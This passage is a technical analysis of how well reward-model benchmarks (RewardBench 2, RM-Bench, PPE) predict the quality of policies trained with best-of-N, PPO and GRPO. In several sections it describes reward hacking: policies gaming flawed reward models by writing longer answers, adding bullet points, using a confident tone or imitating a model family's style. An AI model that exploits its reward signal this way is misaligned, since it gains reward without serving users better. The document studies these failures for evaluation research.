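| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

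The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so they are comparable only down each column.

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2. All nine policies are about as good as the DPO one. Two of these reward models have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies differ by 0.8 points. Much of the 1.2-point spread is therefore probably noise, which no benchmark could predict. Malik and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can be used to roughly identify bad reward models, but that PPO results level off once a reward model is decent. They point out that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) also found that reward models with different accuracies gave similar PPO results.

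Reporting only the best checkpoint may have hidden some differences. If one policy peaks early and then deteriorates while another holds steady, their best checkpoints can look the same, but a developer who doesn't test every checkpoint would end up with quite different policies from the two training runs.

The Llama-based reward models did best on both the benchmark and best-of-16 sampling, yet the policies trained with them barely improved. The one with the highest benchmark score raised the policy's average from 54.1 to 54.5. One of the deliberately poor reward models, which scored 22.1% on the benchmark, below the 25% expected from guessing, left the policy at 54.2.

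### The same recipe on a different base model

Malik and colleagues attribute the Llama-based models' poor results to lineage, the family of models from which a reward model or policy was built. Their table contains a fairly clean test of this. Two of the Llama-based reward models and one Tulu-based model used the same data, learning rate and number of epochs:

| Base of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
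|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, second run | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

Changing the base from Llama to Tulu lowers the benchmark score by at least 4 points and raises the PPO result by about 5. Run-to-run differences of around 1 point are too small to explain this. The researchers also repeated PPO for the mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained.

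This is why RewardBench 2 advises developers to reuse the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than its checkpoint. A developer whose policy is Tulu 3 8B SFT should take the data and settings behind the reward model that scored 72.6 and train a new one from Tulu. The new model will score lower on the benchmark but produce a much better policy. The advice is less helpful for choosing between recipes. Among the nine matched reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is −0.26, and the best policy came from a recipe that scored only 55.5.

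It isn't clear why lineage matters. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B Base, so the problem must come from the fine-tuning stages. It may arise because reward models give slightly higher scores to writing from their own model family. This does no harm under best-of-N, but a PPO policy could earn reward by writing more like Llama without answering any better. One could test this by checking whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct assigns a higher probability to the policy's responses after PPO training than before. Malik and colleagues don't report such a test.

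The lineage result also comes from only three reward models and one alternative base. The researchers left out models such as Qwen because using a reward model with a different tokenizer complicates PPO. A larger project, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), shows that a mismatch isn't always harmful. It trained policies built on Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base with a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the policies improved on nearly every test. The two Qwen generations are related, but these models are no closer to one another than Tulu is to Llama Instruct. A much larger reward model may be able to make up for the mismatch, or the Llama result may be particular to that pair of models.

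### Prompts that the reward model hasn't seen

Malik and colleagues see a second kind of mismatch in the two reward models trained only on Skywork data. The preference data for these models contained different prompts from the ones used in PPO, and the resulting policies scored 57.0 and 58.5 instead of about 60.

The evidence for this effect is weaker. The better of the two reward models has the same base, learning rate and number of epochs as two trained on Tulu data, whose policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. Its policy scored 1.0 to 1.8 points lower, which is not much more than the difference between two runs of one recipe. The Skywork-only models also did worse under best-of-16, which doesn't use PPO, so problems with PPO can't explain that result. They may be worse at judging the skills in these tests, despite high benchmark scores for staying on topic and safety.

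Wang and colleagues found that training often became unstable or even collapsed when they included prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on. They solved this by running reinforcement learning on a subset of the reward model's own training prompts. They also removed mathematics prompts, because a program can check mathematical answers more reliably than a reward model can. Including those prompts had lowered the policy's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics test by 2%.

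Benchmark prompts should be absent from the reward model's training data. If developers run PPO on prompts that were in that data, benchmark accuracy may therefore underestimate the reward model's accuracy during the run. It would help to report accuracy separately on new responses to prompts from the training data and on entirely new prompts. The first figure suits a set-up like Nemotron-Cascade's. If accuracy is much lower on new prompts, developers would have reason not to add any to the PPO run.

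### How three weak reward models change the correlation

Malik and colleagues also list scores for the 17 reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. They observe that all of these benchmarks predict best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly, but they don't give correlations with either outcome. Calculated from their table, the Pearson correlations are:

| Benchmark | Best-of-16, all 17 | PPO, all 17 | Best-of-16, without the three weak models | PPO, without the three weak models |
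|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correctness part | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.29 |

Every benchmark seems to predict PPO results fairly well across all 17 models, but every correlation with PPO results is negative without the three deliberately poor models.

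A single reward model, trained on reversed preferences, accounts for most of this change. It scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and its policy fell to 38.0, far below the starting policy. Removing only this model lowers the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results from 0.72 to 0.21. The 0.72 therefore mostly reflects that a reward model trained on reversed preferences scores badly and ruins the policy, which can be found without a benchmark of 1,865 prompts.

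The negative correlations come from combining two groups of reward models, and they don't mean that a more accurate reward model trains a worse policy. The Llama-based and Skywork-only models have high benchmark scores and poor PPO results, while the nine matched models have lower scores and good results. A line through both groups slopes downward even though there is hardly any trend among the nine. Among all 12 reward models with matched lineage and prompts, including the weak ones, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.88.

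This makes it risky to claim that a new benchmark predicts policy quality better than an old one. Over all 17 reward models, the original RewardBench predicts both outcomes better than RewardBench 2 does. Without the weak models, RewardBench 2 is clearly better at predicting best-of-16 results, and neither benchmark usefully predicts PPO results across lineages. Someone could defend either benchmark by choosing which reward models to include.

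The human-vote part of PPE does best in all four columns, which is surprising because the outcomes are mostly test scores. However, its scores for the 14 better reward models range only from 59.5 to 63.5, and the 14 include several near-duplicates. This evidence is too weak to justify preferring human votes yet, but they are worth trying in a larger comparison.

A fair comparison of benchmarks tests the same reward models on each one and reports correlations with policy quality separately for strong reward models and for those that share the policy's lineage. Repeating at least a few PPO runs would show how much of the difference between policies is noise. If runs of the same recipe differ as much as runs of different recipes, the designer needs harder tests for the policy or a wider range of reward models before comparing benchmarks.

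### How much gain a given accuracy implies

Lineage aside, accuracy leaves out information about how a reward model behaves under optimization. The simplest case, in which all errors would be harmless noise, shows what we could learn from accuracy.

Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions. Let ρ be the correlation between score and true quality across a policy's responses to one prompt. Then

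ρ² = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise).

Take two of these responses at random. The difference in their true quality and the difference in their scores are also normally distributed, again with correlation ρ. The reward model orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. For normal variables, the probability of this is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

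*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* gives the same relation as an integral and solves it numerically.

If a response scores c above average, its expected true quality is ρ²c above average. With an accuracy of 75%, arcsin(ρ) is π/4, so ρ is 0.71 and ρ² is 0.5. When a policy is optimized against this reward model, the expected gain in true quality is therefore half the gain in score.

Even a perfect reward model is limited by what the policy can write, so it is also useful to compare the imperfect model's gain with the perfect model's. Under best-of-N, the imperfect model achieves a fraction ρ of the perfect model's gain for any N. With best-of-16, a perfect reward model raises quality by 1.77 standard deviations on average. A reward model with 75% accuracy raises it by 1.25, or 71% as much, while its scores show a gain equivalent to 2.50.

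| Accuracy | Share of the reported gain that is real (ρ²) | Share of a perfect reward model's best-of-N gain (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 98% | 99% |

Raising accuracy from 70% to 75% adds 12 percentage points to the last column, but raising it from 90% to 95% adds only 4. This could partly explain why decent reward models produced such similar policies in the PPO runs. The table requires accuracy measured on random pairs of the policy's own responses, so readers can't simply look up a published benchmark score in it. A benchmark with unusually easy or hard pairs will give a different accuracy for the same reward model.

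### Equal accuracy with different errors

If real errors were like this noise, accuracy would predict the gain exactly and true quality would never fall. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* compared the predicted curve with best-of-N results from its ten reward models and found outliers, pairs of gold and proxy models with similar accuracy but quite different amounts of overoptimization.

When the gold reward was the model trained on unflipped labels, true quality hardly fell as optimization increased, but when it was a model trained with 15% of the labels flipped, quality eventually declined for nearly all the proxies. The researchers suggest that noise explains the first result and that more complex errors contribute to the second.

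The effect can be large. In a simple example, reward model A has normally distributed noise and an accuracy of 98%. Reward model B ranks responses perfectly, except that it always puts 2% of them at the top because they contain some feature, such as a confident tone. The quality of these responses is average and varies as much as that of the others. About 4% of random pairs include one of them, and B gets half of those pairs right by chance, so its accuracy is also 98%.

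Under best-of-16, A achieves 99.8% of a perfect reward model's gain. B picks an overrated response whenever the 16 include one, which happens 28% of the time, so it achieves only 72% of the perfect gain. With 256 candidates, at least one is overrated 99% of the time, and B's gain almost disappears. A policy trained with PPO against B could learn to produce the overrated feature in every answer.

B's flaw is rare, so it has little effect on accuracy over a random sample of pairs. Measuring accuracy only on the responses that a reward model scores highest would reveal the flaw. The end of a best-of-K curve would also reveal it, if K is large enough for the rare responses to appear.

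The same study also tested public reward models by having each one choose among 32 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o graded the choices on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. Higher RewardBench accuracy generally went with better grades, but reward models with similar accuracy got noticeably different grades. Some of this variation could come from GPT-4o's grading, since MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

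### Scores too close together to teach

A reward model can also order every pair correctly and still be a poor choice for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin and colleagues found that results in RLHF also depend on the variance of the scores the reward model gives to a policy's responses to the same prompt. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy learns slowly.

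The reason is visible in the formula for a policy-gradient update. Imagine a policy with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible response. A higher logit makes that response more likely. To increase the average reward, training changes each logit in proportion to

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

If all the rewards are close to the average, every change is close to zero, even if the rewards are in perfect order. The size of the whole update can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards.

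Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 10% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and a poor one 80% of the time, with true qualities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward model C | Reward model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Poor | 80% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

C orders all three pairs correctly and D gets one wrong, but at the start of training, true quality rises about 16 times as fast with D. D therefore produces the better policy when the training budget is limited. After enough steps, C would produce the better one, because training with D eventually makes the policy favor the good answer over the excellent one.

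The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. A reward model may score strong answers far above weak ones but give almost the same score to everything one policy writes. A benchmark with responses from many models can't detect this, and the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. This might also help explain the lineage effect in the PPO runs, but Malik and colleagues don't report the variance.

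Low variance is partly a matter of scale. Multiplying every score by 10 makes a reward model's updates 10 times as large and weakens the KL penalty by the same factor, with no change in accuracy. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt by subtracting the average reward of the sampled responses and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. C would no longer be slow under GRPO. But the division also magnifies meaningless differences. If a policy gives eight equally good answers and the reward model's scores differ by 0.01 because of noise, GRPO scales those differences up to the same size as real ones.

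Developers can check for this without labels. They can sample 16 responses from the policy for each of a few hundred prompts, score them, and divide the typical standard deviation within a prompt by the standard deviation across all the scores. A low ratio suggests slow learning if the algorithm doesn't rescale rewards, and amplified noise if it does. A high ratio isn't necessarily good, because reward model B's flaw would also increase it, so the ratio can supplement accuracy but not replace it.

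### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes an explanation before its verdict, so researchers can check whether the explanation makes sense. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this after finding that two generative reward models with almost the same accuracy had opposite effects on a policy.

| Measure | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
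| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on PPE human votes | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Correct verdicts with a faulty explanation, HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Correct verdicts with a faulty explanation, RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Correct verdicts with a faulty explanation, PPE human votes | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The RewardBench 2 accuracies are higher than usual because Lai and colleagues split each set of four responses into three pairs.

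Two runs trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings but different reward models. The reward rose steadily in both. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

One of their examples suggests how this can happen. A user writes that a presentation went terribly. The better response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the worse one is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. A reward model that chooses the better response because of its bullet points gets the pair right. In training, it will also reward bullet points in unsympathetic answers, and adding them is easier for a policy than learning to be sympathetic.

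Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each benchmark pair and judged whether the reward model's explanation gave the same main reason. The fidelity score is the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching explanation. Its correlation with policy quality was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the test, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

These correlations depend heavily on RRM-32B. The published figures fit seven reward models almost exactly: the six in the paper's table of policy results plus RRM-32B, if the policy trained with it averaged about 54.8. (The starting policy averaged 53.9, so this would have to be a checkpoint from before the worst of the collapse.) Leaving out RRM-32B gives the following:

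| Test | Accuracy, as published | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, as published | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still beats ordinary accuracy on all three tests, but accuracy no longer looks useless. With only six models, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Lineage may also have contributed to RRM-32B's failure, because the other six reward models, like the policy, are all versions of Qwen3.

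Lai and colleagues got better evidence by training the reward models further. Rewarding Qwen3-8B only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the average score of the policy it trained fell slightly, from 58.1 to 57.6. Rewarding it for both a correct verdict and a matching explanation gave almost the same accuracy, 89.8%, but raised the policy average to 59.7. The pattern was similar for the 14B version, whose policy average was 59.1 before further training, 59.4 after training on verdicts alone and 61.7 after training on both. These comparisons hold the base model constant, so lineage can't explain the differences. However, they rest on one policy run each. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations in the reward models' training data, so the fidelity score partly measures how well they learned to explain things as Gemini does.

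Most reward models return a number without an explanation. A benchmark can test whether that number depends on superficial features by varying style, as RM-Bench does, or it can look inside the reward model. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, March 2026) takes the second approach, using six probing tasks that each cover a different dimension of preference. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a response from the reward model's internal activations. The paper reports that probing results correlate strongly with the quality of trained policies, and that reward models struggle to capture several dimensions at once. A successful probe shows that the reward model has the information, but not that its score uses it. The researchers therefore added a second method, which identifies the dimensions that matter for a particular score.

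### What a few points on RewardBench can hide

Small differences in accuracy between reward models of different sizes can also have larger consequences. For the Nemotron-Cascade project, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the same kind of preference data. RewardBench scores rose from 92.0 for the 7B model to 93.2 for 14B, 93.6 for 32B and 95.2 for 72B. They then used reward models from this range to train a 7B policy with GRPO.

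The policy trained with the 72B reward model scored highest on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests, when the scoring corrected for style. The policy trained with the 7B model scored much higher without that correction than with it, largely because its answers had become longer. Answer length stayed far more stable with the 72B model. The policy trained with the 72B model also scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025, but differences on code were within 1%.

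RewardBench correctly ranked the largest reward model first. But a 3-point gap between two scores above 90 hardly indicates that one reward model will train a policy to write longer answers and the other won't. Wang and colleagues found more generally that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but the top-scoring model didn't always lead to the best one. They think that scores on the benchmark are close to the ceiling, and that susceptibility to shortcuts like length matters more at that level.

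The training method probably exaggerated the difference. All the runs omitted a KL penalty, which suited the 72B model. Wang and colleagues say that smaller reward models give noisier rewards and need a KL penalty and other safeguards to keep training stable. With those safeguards, the 7B model might have come closer to the 72B model. A developer limited to a small reward model should therefore test it with the training recipe it will need, and compare answer lengths before and after training.

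### Goodhart's law for benchmark designers

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law usually applies to policies that exploit a reward model, or to developers who tune reward models to a benchmark. Kim and colleagues extend it to benchmark designers.

Kim and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs by how well each predicted γ, their measure of how far a reward model's best-of-N picks fall short of ideal ones. Designs that predicted γ better generally predicted PPO results better too, but only up to a point. One design had an r² of close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another correlated less with γ but had an r² above 0.83 with PPO results. They conclude that designers should use γ to check a benchmark, but shouldn't try to maximize the benchmark's correlation with it.

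The advice is sensible, but these figures are weak evidence for a Goodhart effect. The two designs use the same three-to-three responses and differ only in whether they score them by strict accuracy or the matrix score. γ comes from best-of-N sampling, and strict accuracy is better suited to that method. The PPO comparison includes only ten reward models, so the gap could also be due to chance.

A stronger reason for caution is that the best-scoring design may have won by chance. Suppose 16 designs all have a true correlation of 0.80 with policy quality, and a designer tests each on ten reward models and keeps the one with the highest measured correlation. If the errors were independent, that design would typically show a correlation of about 0.94, although it is no better than the rest. Real designs tested on the same reward models have related errors, so the inflation would be smaller,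 but the selection would still favor whichever design happened to suit those ten models.

As with any model selected on limited data, a designer can choose between benchmark designs using one group of reward models, then report the correlation for another group that had no part in the choice. Related reward models should go in the same group, since a near-duplicate of a model used for selection barely tests the design on anything new. If resources allow for a second policy from a different family, it should also be reserved for the final check. For PPO, this may leave only a handful of runs and therefore a wide confidence interval, but that result is still more informative than a high correlation from the reward models used to choose the design.
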